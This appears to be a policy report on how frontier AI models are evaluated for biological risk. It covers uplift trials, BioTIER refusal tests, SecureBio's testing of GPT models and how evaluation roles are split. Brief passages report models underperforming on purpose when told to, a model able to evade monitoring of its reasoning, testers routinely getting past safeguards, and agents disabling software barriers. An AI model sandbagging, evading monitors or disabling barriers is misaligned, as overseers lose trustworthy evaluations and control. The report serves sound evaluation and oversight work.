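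The administration has been just as reluctant to release the rules for testing. In response to a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, it agreed in September to produce documents about its voluntary framework, but then withheld key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secrecy is harder to justify for these rules than for the results of a biological test, because developers need to know which rules apply to them, and a list of deadlines and responsible officials would not help anyone make a weapon.

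Taylor (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026) argues that powerful systems need regular checks against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Taylor, who is credited with establishing CAISI and now runs an AI company, points to mathematics, where outsiders can check an AI's proof. This works less well for biology, because a published set of questions would reveal what experts consider dangerous, and developers could train their models on it. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, makes a more modest demand. Bettelheim and Owens quote him as saying that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for the gravest national security risks. Readers also need enough information to judge the quality of the review, which a reporting standard can help provide.

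### STREAM, a standard for reporting biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and produced a three-page template that a developer can fill in. The questions fall under six headings:

- Threat relevance: Which capability and threat model does the test address? What score would show that the model has the worrying capability, or that it lacks it? What does a typical question look like?
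- Construction and grading: How many questions are there, and of what type? Who or what graded the answers, and how well did the graders agree?
- Elicitation, meaning how the testers drew out the model's ability: Which exact version did they test, with which safeguards switched on, and using what methods?
- Performance: What were the average and best scores, how uncertain are they, and how many times did the testers run the test?
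- Baseline: How well did people do, who were they, and how did their test differ from the model's? If nobody tested people, why not, and what is the comparison?
- Interpretation: What does the developer conclude, and what evidence would prove it wrong? How does it expect the next models to perform? How long did people have to study the results before release, and did they disagree?

The questions about safeguards make it harder for a company to use the common trick of reporting only the scores of a model that refuses dangerous questions. The questions about interpretation are the most uncomfortable for a company, because it might have to tell the public, for example, that its experts had two days to read the results and disagreed about them.

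STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test that is fully reported could score higher than an excellent test whose report left things out. The standard is written for benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance for human uplift studies.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and print a statement from that party. Readers then know that a competent outsider has seen the missing evidence. This works only if the institute is free to make public statements. Until the American pause ends, a developer would be safer asking UK AISI or a private evaluator with suitable biologists.

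### One result in four versions

In an invented example, evaluators give 200 questions on yoghurt-making to a helpful-only version of "Model K", and it gets 144 right. The step of cooling the milk counts as hazardous here, an informant's report about a foreign dairy is a state secret, and the developer's purchase of some notebooks is a trade secret.

| Reader | What the version tells them | What it leaves out |
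|---|---|---|
| Full team, with clearances and nondisclosure agreements | Model K scored 72% (95% confidence interval 66–78%), and 12 dairy scientists averaged 58%. It got 19 of 20 questions on cooling the milk. An informant reports that apprentices at a foreign dairy keep failing at this step. The model probably learned it from notebooks that the developer bought from a cheese company. | Nothing |
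| Developer | The same scores, the result on cooling and the probable role of the notebooks. "Our government partners consider cooling the most important step. Please deal with it first and reply within ten days." | The informant and the foreign dairy |
| Allied governments | The same scores and the result on cooling. "Apprentices elsewhere are known to have trouble with this step." | The informant, the name of the dairy and the notebooks |
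| Public | The same scores. "The model did especially well on one step, which we are not naming. The developer has changed its filters, and we have retested them. An independent institute has read the full results and confirms that they support this summary." | The step, the intelligence and the notebooks |

The scores are identical in all four versions. Evaluators may leave information out, but they should not soften a number for one audience, such as by changing 72% against 58% to "roughly expert level", because somebody will eventually compare the versions. They also note in the public version that something is missing, so readers do not mistake it for the whole result.

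For the allied version, the intelligence agency that runs the informant has to approve the sentence about apprentices, and the developer has to agree to share the scores. If the developer also allowed the evaluators to mention the notebooks, the evaluators could do so without consulting the agency.

Documents that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when someone reads them together. If the developer states in its release notes that it has tightened its filters on cooling milk, anyone with the public summary can work out which step the evaluators refused to name. One person with access to everything should therefore read all four versions alongside whatever the developer plans to publish.

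The evaluators should draft the public version before the test begins, with blanks for the numbers, and get everyone to approve the wording then. A developer that has already accepted the sentence "Model K scored __%, and dairy scientists averaged __%" will find it hard to argue later that the sentence is too dangerous to publish. The draft should also say that the test used only written questions, because outscoring scientists on these doesn't show that a model can help someone do practical work.

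## Running capability tests, laboratory studies and safeguard checks together

A complete biological evaluation combines quick tests with slow ones. Question sets and computer tasks take days, so evaluators can run them on every new model. A high score is a reason to pay for a laboratory study, which takes months. Its results are hard to apply to a newer model unless both models have been tested on the same question sets.

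The first joint evaluation by two governments tested a model's capabilities and safeguards but left out the slower work of measuring uplift, by comparing how well people do tasks with and without the model. The American and British institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results in November 2024. Each institute contributed its own tests, and they compared Claude with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. In biology, Claude did worse than human experts on most tasks but better at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, and its scores improved when it had software tools. Both institutes routinely got past its safeguards. They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time.

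### Four studies of people using AI

Several later studies compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes one on writing laboratory instructions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Scale AI and SecureBio, covers a range of computer tasks. Two more took place in laboratories. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot at Los Alamos in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a much larger trial run by the non-profit Active Site.

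The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals, which indicate how far chance could have moved each result.

| Study | People compared | Task | Result | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Non-experts with frontier models or with the internet alone | Write instructions for one hard virology task | Odds of a workable protocol 4.7 times higher with AI (2.8–7.9) | Ran the study |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 novices, with several models or with the internet alone | Eight sets of computer tasks | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times higher with AI (2.63–6.87) | No government authors; used UK AISI's testing software |
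| Los Alamos | 10 staff new to laboratory work: 5 with ChatGPT and the internet, 5 with the internet alone | A three-day experiment with bacteria | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without; too few people for a firm result | Designed, staffed and hosted the study |
| Active Site | 153 novices: 77 with several models and the internet, 76 with the internet alone | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 finished the core tasks with AI, 5 of 76 without; ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | No government funding; used a NIST random-number service |

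### What the computer studies found

UK AISI's study found that the odds of writing a workable protocol, the step-by-step instructions that scientists follow in a laboratory, were 4.7 times higher with AI than in the internet group. Odds are successes divided by failures, so this roughly means "almost five times as likely" only when success is rare. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with AI would be 34%, or 3.4 times as high. If half had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 82%, or 1.6 times as high. Anyone who commissions such a study should ask for the two success rates as well as the ratio.

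The institute has also tested models working alone. PhD holders averaged 38% on its set of more than 280 biology questions, and the best models beat that score by up to 60%. Models began to write workable protocols in late 2024, and the institute checked selected ones in a laboratory. The models did less well at designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use as a tool. They could find the right pieces online but struggled to put them together in the right order. People in the Active Site trial had the same weakness.

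The Scale AI and SecureBio study tested a much wider set of tasks and found a similar figure, 4.16, which is also an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with AI gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. The ten people in the non-science group alternated between working with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison. This design makes good use of a small group, but much of the result still depends on those ten people. Some participants had evaluated language models before, unlike ordinary novices.

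Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices with the internet alone. The novices had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favours the novices. The models alone often did better than the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49% and the novices using them scored 25%. People with more practice at using AI might therefore have gained more.

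AI made no clear difference on one task, a long virology design problem. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the searching AI would otherwise have done. They also left out part of the instructions by accident, so this result is weak evidence either way.

Older models gave much less help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant. It also cites an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which AI made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. The tasks differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, within about two years, studies done on computers went from finding no clear uplift to finding a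 large one.

### What happened in the laboratories

The volunteers at Los Alamos tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin. Everyone had the same equipment and materials, and the AI group used OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five people with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. In groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues give the total without AI as three of five, but their account of the individual attempts adds up to two.

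Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what novices can do alone. The pilot was more useful as a test of the study's methods. Five of the six first-attempt failures came on the second day, which a single pass-or-fail result would not have shown. The researchers therefore recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. While planning the study, they also found that a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound gave wrong instructions about equipment, repeatedly telling people to press a red button that their machines did not have.

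Los Alamos supplied the scientists, laboratory, volunteers and ethics review. The team concluded that a good test task is one hardly anyone can finish without AI, since otherwise there is no room for AI to help. Active Site had the opposite problem, because hardly anyone finished its tasks with or without AI.

Active Site gave its novices a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, so blocked requests probably do not explain the result.

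The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a person finished three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. AI did not increase the number who did, though it seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without, which was significant. The researchers did not adjust for having made several comparisons, so this result is promising but tentative. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and fell behind only at the end of the DNA task.

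Government had almost no part in the trial, but the researchers used a public random-number service run by NIST to assign people to groups. Outsiders can therefore check that nobody rigged the assignment.

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, had earlier announced a large laboratory study of novices. Its results have almost certainly been published, because it appears to be the Active Site trial, which came out in February 2026. Both organisations funded that trial, and it matches the plan in the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, which included an internet-only comparison group, a laboratory of the same safety level and a board of outside experts to review the results before publication. However, the announcement mentions a single leading AI model, while the trial's participants could choose among several.

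### The uncertainty in the Active Site result

People with AI finished the core tasks 0.79 times as often as people without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine people finished, and two more successes in the AI group would have given that group the higher success rate.

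The researchers had expected much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and on those assumptions 150 people were enough. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A government would probably want to know if an AI doubled a novice's odds, but this trial would more likely than not have missed it.

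A much larger effect is harder to reconcile with the data. If the odds of success with AI had been 4.16 times the internet group's, the figure from the computer study, about 17 of the 77 people with AI (23%) would have finished, but only four did. Even the top of the confidence interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the computer and laboratory results.

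The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model to make better use of the data. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of at least some benefit. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than the measure they had chosen in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there is "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair reading, but the evidence falls well short of showing that AI does not help novices.

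The trial's result surprised people who study the subject. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. They forecast a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to a reflection by one of the trial's senior authors (METR, 2026). The trial also measured the success rate of novices without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

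### Why AI helped more on computers than in the laboratory

The Active Site trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio study used largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the gap.

Much of the difference in results comes from what the studies measured. In the computer study, each correct answer counted, and participants could hand in what the model had written. About 80% of the people with AI said it gave them direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out the advice themselves, and anyone who completed only two of the three core tasks counted as having failed. With about 94% of people failing, partial help hardly showed up in the main result. A larger trial would have narrowed the uncertainty, but at such low completion rates it would have needed many more people.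 Easier tasks or a longer trial might have been a cheaper way to learn the same thing.

The evidence is mixed for the usual explanation of the rest of the gap, which is that novices lack tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what to do with your hands. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which begins with a choice that a person can make on a computer.

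Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined that choice by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for the task, the trial had recorded 56 as requesting the right pieces of DNA, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded, a 41% success rate for the hands-on part and about twice what the original count implied. The 29 may have been more capable than the other participants, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. Even so, some of what looked like clumsiness in the laboratory began with wrong advice from a model.

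Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that earlier models made and cope better with badly worded questions. Repeating the trial with current models could therefore show more uplift, so the 2025 result is a poor basis for judging a model released in late 2026.

Current models are still unreliable at planning this kind of work from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra did best on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test published in October, but produced an acceptable full protocol only 27% of the time. It failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 protocol tasks. The models seldom lacked basic knowledge, but they made errors that an experienced biologist would catch and a novice would be much less likely to notice.

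Trial results also depend on how well participants use AI. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Yet people who used the models more did no better in the cell task. METR points out that a trial measures the model's ability and its users' ability together, and could understate the real effect if users learn slowly or a new model lacks good tools built around it. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be outside, because Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and nobody had to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

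Some biologists think inexperience was never much protection against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since many participants learned to grow cells in eight weeks without a teacher. But only 9 of 153 finished all the core tasks, even in good conditions and with harmless materials. Inexperience was therefore still a serious obstacle in 2025, though it may not remain one.

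### Keeping laboratory evidence up to date

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for leading biology benchmarks, one of which cost an estimated $2.9 million. Once a team has recruited its participants, adding another model is fairly cheap. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR thinks the main constraint is finding people who can run such trials well.

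METR's post proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, alongside quick tests of every model. If a new model scores no higher on the quick tests than the models in the last trial, that trial's result probably still applies. If it scores much higher, evaluators should treat the result as out of date until the next trial. This schedule works only for releases that a company can partly undo, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it runs itself. If people have already downloaded the model, a worrying result six months later comes too late for the developer to restrict it.

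Simulated laboratories may eventually help provide evidence between trials. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it could on its own, using harmless organisms. Evaluators can run a simulation on every new model, and it covers a longer sequence of work than a question set does. However, it cannot show whether an untrained person could do that work by hand.

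Part of the budget should also go to pilot studies. Los Alamos used a task that many people could do without AI, and Active Site used tasks that hardly anyone could finish. A pilot lasting a few weeks with a small group would help to find a task of intermediate difficulty. A national laboratory is well placed to run such a pilot for a larger trial that another organisation conducts.

### What BioTIER measures

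Laboratory and computer studies indicate how much a model could help. How much help the public can get depends on the safeguards, and BioTIER is one of the few published tests that measure them specifically for biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, explain that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and that each prompt had to win unanimous approval over three rounds of review. The prompts vary in tone, length and technical level, so that a model cannot do well just by refusing whenever it sees an alarming word. They fall into three sets:

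| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The small group of most dangerous topics | Nobody, except specially vetted biosecurity testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research methods that could help or harm | Verified researchers, but not the general public |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless questions, some of them close to a dangerous topic | Everyone |

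A model gets one score for refusing the first two sets and another for answering the third.

SecureBio has run the test on 52 models from ten developers. The share of dangerous questions that a model refused ranged from less than a tenth to almost all. Nearly every model answered nearly every harmless question. No model with downloadable weights refused even half of the dangerous questions, which limits how much a strong filter on one company's product can protect the public.

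Even the separate refusal score can hide whether a safeguard is stricter with the most dangerous questions, as a well-designed one would be. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model called Beam refused 63% of the questions in the most dangerous set and 67% of those in the dual-use set. Evaluators should therefore ask for all three scores.

BioTIER uses direct questions, with no attempt to trick the model, so it measures what a careless or curious user would get. A determined attacker might get more. It also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so a wrong or useless answer to a dangerous question counts against a model as much as a correct one. SecureBio plans to add tests of jailbreak resistance, questions in other languages and a measure of answer quality.

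### The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol covered both capabilities and safeguards. For the capability tests, OpenAI switched off its biological filters and supplied a "railfree" version, its term for a helpful-only model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the release candidate outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. It improved most over GPT-5.5 on a test of facts that only a handful of specialists know, scoring 68%, about nine percentage points higher.

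UK AISI, a government institute, built one of the tests, ReproBAIT, with SecureBio. The test, described in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), measures whether an AI can recreate a specialised biological model from limited public information. If it can, keeping the biological model private offers less protection than its developers hope. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. UK AISI could contribute to this evaluation without running it, and a shared test like this can be useful in many evaluations that a government institute has no time to join.

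Another test measured whether a model could defeat the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. The version without guardrails set a new record, although its approach would be inconvenient in practice. The release candidate refused the task outright. Testing only the release candidate would have shown that the safeguard worked, but not what the model could do without it.

The BioTIER result was less reassuring. After OpenAI released the model to a limited group of customers, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, and the model had record scores in biology. It answered 99% of safe prompts, which suggests that OpenAI could have made the safeguards somewhat stricter without seriously inconveniencing biologists.

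BioTIER does not test whether the company would ban an account that keeps asking such questions. The 66% applies only to the product on the day of the test. While finishing its original study, SecureBio saw the refusal score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rise by almost 30% in three months, after Google added filters, with no loss on harmless questions. The refusal score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro fell over the same period.

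SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most scores barely moved between early October and early November. The exception was an Anthropic model that went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to answering 57%. Anyone relying on its launch scores would have misjudged how much legitimate biology it blocked.

### Testing, fixing and testing again

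A safeguard test is most useful when the developer can act on it and the testers can check the repair, as UK AISI and CAISI did with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. One round of this work has five steps:

1. The evaluators test the helpful-only version, so that they know which abilities the safeguards have to protect. UK AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, which weakens a low score as evidence that there is little to protect.
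2. They put a fixed set of dangerous and harmless questions to the release version, while skilled testers look for weaknesses that the fixed set would miss.
3. They report each weakness privately. Biologists judge how much the model's answer would have helped someone, so that the developer can deal with the worst problems first.
4. The developer repairs the safeguards and tells the evaluators which parts of the product have changed.
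5. The evaluators repeat the tests that found the weakness, try new questions on the same topics, and check that ordinary biologists can still get answers.

The new questions in the last step are easy to leave out when time is short. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 97 of 100 harmless ones. After a repair, it refuses 98 of the same dangerous questions but only 80 of 100 new ones that are equally hard, and it answers 88 of the harmless questions. The developer could truthfully announce that refusals had risen from 70% to 98%, but most of that gain applies only to questions the developer had already seen. A rise from 70% to 80% is the better estimate, and the model now also refuses nine more of every hundred harmless questions.

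Evaluators should therefore withhold some questions from the developer in every round. They also need to retest the whole product, since a change that blocks one kind of request can let another through. If a serious weakness is still unfixed when time runs out, they should record that, along with how long they spent looking for others. After release, an automated set like BioTIER can run every few weeks at little cost, and an unexpected change in either score is a good reason to bring the skilled testers back.

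## Dividing the work among governments, companies and independent reviewers

If one company writes a biological test, runs it, chooses the passing score and decides whether to release the model, nobody else can catch its mistakes. Dividing the work helps, but every extra organisation takes time to brief and adds to the risk of a leak. An evaluation involves six tasks: writing the threat model, building the test, running it, checking the analysis, setting the threshold (the score that calls for stronger safeguards or a delay), and deciding what to do with the AI model.

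Five kinds of organisation can take on these roles, and each has at least one serious weakness.

| Organisation | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best; often buys in biology | Complete | Lowest, since it profits from release | Days |
| Government institute | Strong at testing; can consult people with classified knowledge | By agreement, sometimes deep | Nothing to sell, but exposed to politics | Days to weeks; longer for classified work |
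| Independent evaluator (SecureBio, RAND) | Strong in biology and testing | Whatever the developer grants | Depends on who pays | Days to weeks |
| University group | Deepest on particular organisms and methods | Usually only the public product | High, unless developers fund it | Months |
| Industry body (Frontier Model Forum) | Pooled from its members | None of its own | Low on questions that affect all its members | Months |

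### Who should do what

| Role | Who should lead | Who else should take part |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the threat model | Government institute | Developers, which see real attempts at misuse; the industry body |
| Building the test | Independent evaluator | University groups, which have unpublished data |
| Running it | Developer for every version; an outsider as well for a major new model | Government institute, for questions that draw on secret knowledge |
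| Checking the analysis | Someone who neither built nor ran the test | Biologists from a university |
| Setting the threshold | Government institute, before anyone sees the results | Developers and independent experts, as advisers |
| Deciding | Developer, unless a law gives the power to a government | Government institute, which should see the findings first |

Governments should lead on the threat model because only they can check it against classified cases, but an industry body can still add a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) draws on experts from member companies and elsewhere to describe what could happen when AI agents operate specialised biological software. Agents might let less skilled people use this software, or help skilled people make something more harmful than they could before. A company that tests its chatbot without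 this software could miss both risks. But the forum should not set the threshold, because its members all sell AI and a strict threshold could cost them all money.

University groups are usually too slow to test a model in the weeks before its launch. Their most useful contribution is unpublished data, because a model cannot have memorised the answers. An academic collaborator gave OpenAI unpublished laboratory measurements for one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. For a test of the newer GPT-6.2, seven academics supplied 21 results that were not yet public, according to the system card, as quoted by Turner.

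Only developers have the access to test every version of a model, but independent evaluators can choose questions that no developer has asked. RAND, which gets most of its money from the US government, has studied whether AI agents can select and operate biological tools and, in a second study, whether software barriers would stop them. The Frontier Model Forum cites both studies and concludes from the second that barriers built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may bypass or disable them.

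Checking the analysis is probably the role that takes an outsider the least work. A biologist who has the model's full answers, not just its scores, can find a misgraded question or an overstated conclusion in a few days.

Developers should be more willing to give up setting the threshold than any other role. Once a company knows its model's score, even honest staff will find it hard to judge what score should worry them. Technical expertise also can't settle how much risk the public should bear. But developers still set their own thresholds, as OpenAI did for Astra.

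### Who evaluated GPT-6 Astra

The system card that OpenAI published with Astra on 3 September 2026 is unusually detailed about biology. The table below shows what OpenAI did itself and the outside work related to biology. The card also names Irregular, Gray Swan and Apollo Research, which tested other things, such as hacking ability. It does not identify the four red-teaming firms.

| Tester | What it tested | Access |
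|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Four tests of help for novices and four of help for experts, plus two that it was retiring | Complete, including a helpful-only version |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, computer tasks, refusals, and questions put by its own experts | Pre-release and helpful-only versions with filters off; two versions with safeguards |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | Ways past the safeguards | A test interface that showed which stage had blocked a request |
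| UK AISI | Alignment, and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning | The model's raw reasoning, for a limited time |

SecureBio is the only outside organisation the card names as having tested Astra's biological capabilities. UK AISI worked on different questions, but it found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, which makes a low biology score harder to trust. The institute said it had not tested whether Astra actually evades monitoring, and that it had run out of time for part of the work.

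OpenAI wrote the threat model itself, with outside advice. It built three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and showed them to a few trusted third parties. It is preparing four more scenarios for AI models that could help experts create new threats. To improve these, it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists.

OpenAI also set the thresholds. For three new tests of how well the model can help experts, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing the numbers was difficult. Astra scored well below all three thresholds. It came closer on an older test, which involves predicting how well altered versions of a gene-therapy virus will assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. A threshold of 0.5 would have been about as easy to defend, and Astra would have crossed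 it. The result therefore depended on OpenAI's choice of threshold, though crossing the lower one would not necessarily have changed the company's overall rating.

OpenAI rated Astra "High" for biology, meaning that it might give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It did not rate Astra "Critical", the level for help with highly dangerous new threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group received a confidential report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

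OpenAI led five of the six roles and shared the sixth, which was running the tests. Outsiders also built some of the tests, including SecureBio's virology questions. OpenAI took its threshold for those questions from SecureBio's study of human experts. SecureBio therefore had more influence than the word "external" suggests. If its questions overlook a danger, OpenAI's own testing and the outside check could both miss it.

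### What OpenAI left out, and how Anthropic compares

OpenAI had good reason to withhold the scenarios, which could give an attacker ideas. Other omissions are harder to justify. In the biology sections, OpenAI does not give the dates on which SecureBio received the model and reported back, or say whether anyone outside the company read the complete results before release. It reports that 14 experts took part in the survey, but not who they were or how much their answers differed. It also does not report whether the Safety Advisory Group was unanimous. The STREAM standard of McCaslin and colleagues calls for reporting how long people had to study the results and whether they disagreed, and the card includes neither for biology.

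It is also unclear whether any government tested Astra's biological capabilities. Before the launch, OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model, but the statement was mainly about cyberattacks. The card doesn't mention biological tests by any agency. CAISI may have run some without saying so publicly, as it has said nothing publicly about other American models since June.

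SecureBio has since filled some of these gaps for the next model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the whole timetable:

- 26 October: SecureBio receives access.
- 30 October: It sends OpenAI preliminary findings.
- 6 November: OpenAI supplies updated versions, close to the ones it plans to launch.
- 13 November: SecureBio delivers its final report.
- 17 November: OpenAI releases the model.

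SecureBio's early report gave OpenAI time to fix a weakness before launch. Within four days, the outside evaluator had found that the first version, with its biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make. Earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent a version that refused every request on that test. The full product's filters had blocked these requests all along, but someone might get past the filters, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer, and the model's own refusals would then be the remaining protection. If SecureBio had waited until 13 November to report, OpenAI would have had four days to repair the model and get it retested.

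Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar division of work. Anthropic also used tests from SecureBio and other outside groups. Its Frontier Red Team wrote up the results, and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised that report. The report and the critique went to the chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer, who decided which level of safeguards the model needed. One useful difference is that Anthropic identifies the team that challenged the analysis, while OpenAI mentions only the group that made the recommendation. An internal reviewer can catch a weak argument, but is less likely to stop a launch that the company badly wants. At both companies, people responsible for the company's commercial success made the final decision.

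### Levels of assurance

An outside review can range from a week of questions to a long investigation of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a review deserves. The access levels AL1 to AL3 are a separate scale that describes only the access an evaluator receives.

At AAL-1, reviewers depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a single system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they suggest as a near-term goal for the leading developers, reviewers see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the company as a whole. Reviewers take less for granted at AAL-3 and less again at AAL-4, where they can rule out serious deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4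 is feasible yet.

SecureBio's work on Astra was probably close to AAL-1. SecureBio tested particular versions of one model thoroughly, but had to trust that OpenAI had supplied the right ones. In a biological review at AAL-2, reviewers might also read the records of what the developer removed from the training data, interview the staff who wrote the threat model, and check who inside the company can use the helpful-only version. Tests of the public product would not reveal the danger from that internal access.

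AAL-2 is a sensible target for the few companies whose models already worry biologists. Reaching it would take more time and trust than most current contracts allow, so a developer could begin by showing reviewers one extra item, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved the release.

### What independence requires

A reviewer outside a company can still depend on it. The most useful questions about a reviewer's independence are who pays the reviewer, who picks them, and who may publish the findings.

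SecureBio lists several sources of funding in its review of 2025: a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, licence fees from AI companies that use its tests, a research contract with CAISI and a share of a contract with the EU AI Office. With this mix of funders, no single company seems able to close it down, but much of the money comes, directly or through the forum, from developers whose models it tests.

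SecureBio also helps build the models it later evaluates. It gave developers lists of dangerous topics to remove from their training data, and developers used these lists for several frontier models. If SecureBio left a topic off a list, its own test could easily overlook the same topic. This is a reason to have somebody else check that part of the evaluation, but not to exclude SecureBio, which knows more about this work than almost anyone else.

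Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to disclose all financial relationships, and they want people to wait before moving between a developer and a reviewer, in either direction. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make reviewers less dependent on the company under review. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that a government institute uses to hire reviewers. Disclosure is a better place to start than strict waiting periods, because so few people can do this work in biology that a wait of even a year might leave an evaluation without a virologist.

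Developers mostly pick their own reviewers, and they can also influence when a review takes place, what it covers and what the public sees of it. After testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio publicly thanked OpenAI "for the opportunity", a courtesy that reflects OpenAI's freedom to invite someone else or nobody. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot seek out a lenient reviewer. California's planned list of verification organisations could help prevent this if the state, rather than the developer, chose the reviewer from it.

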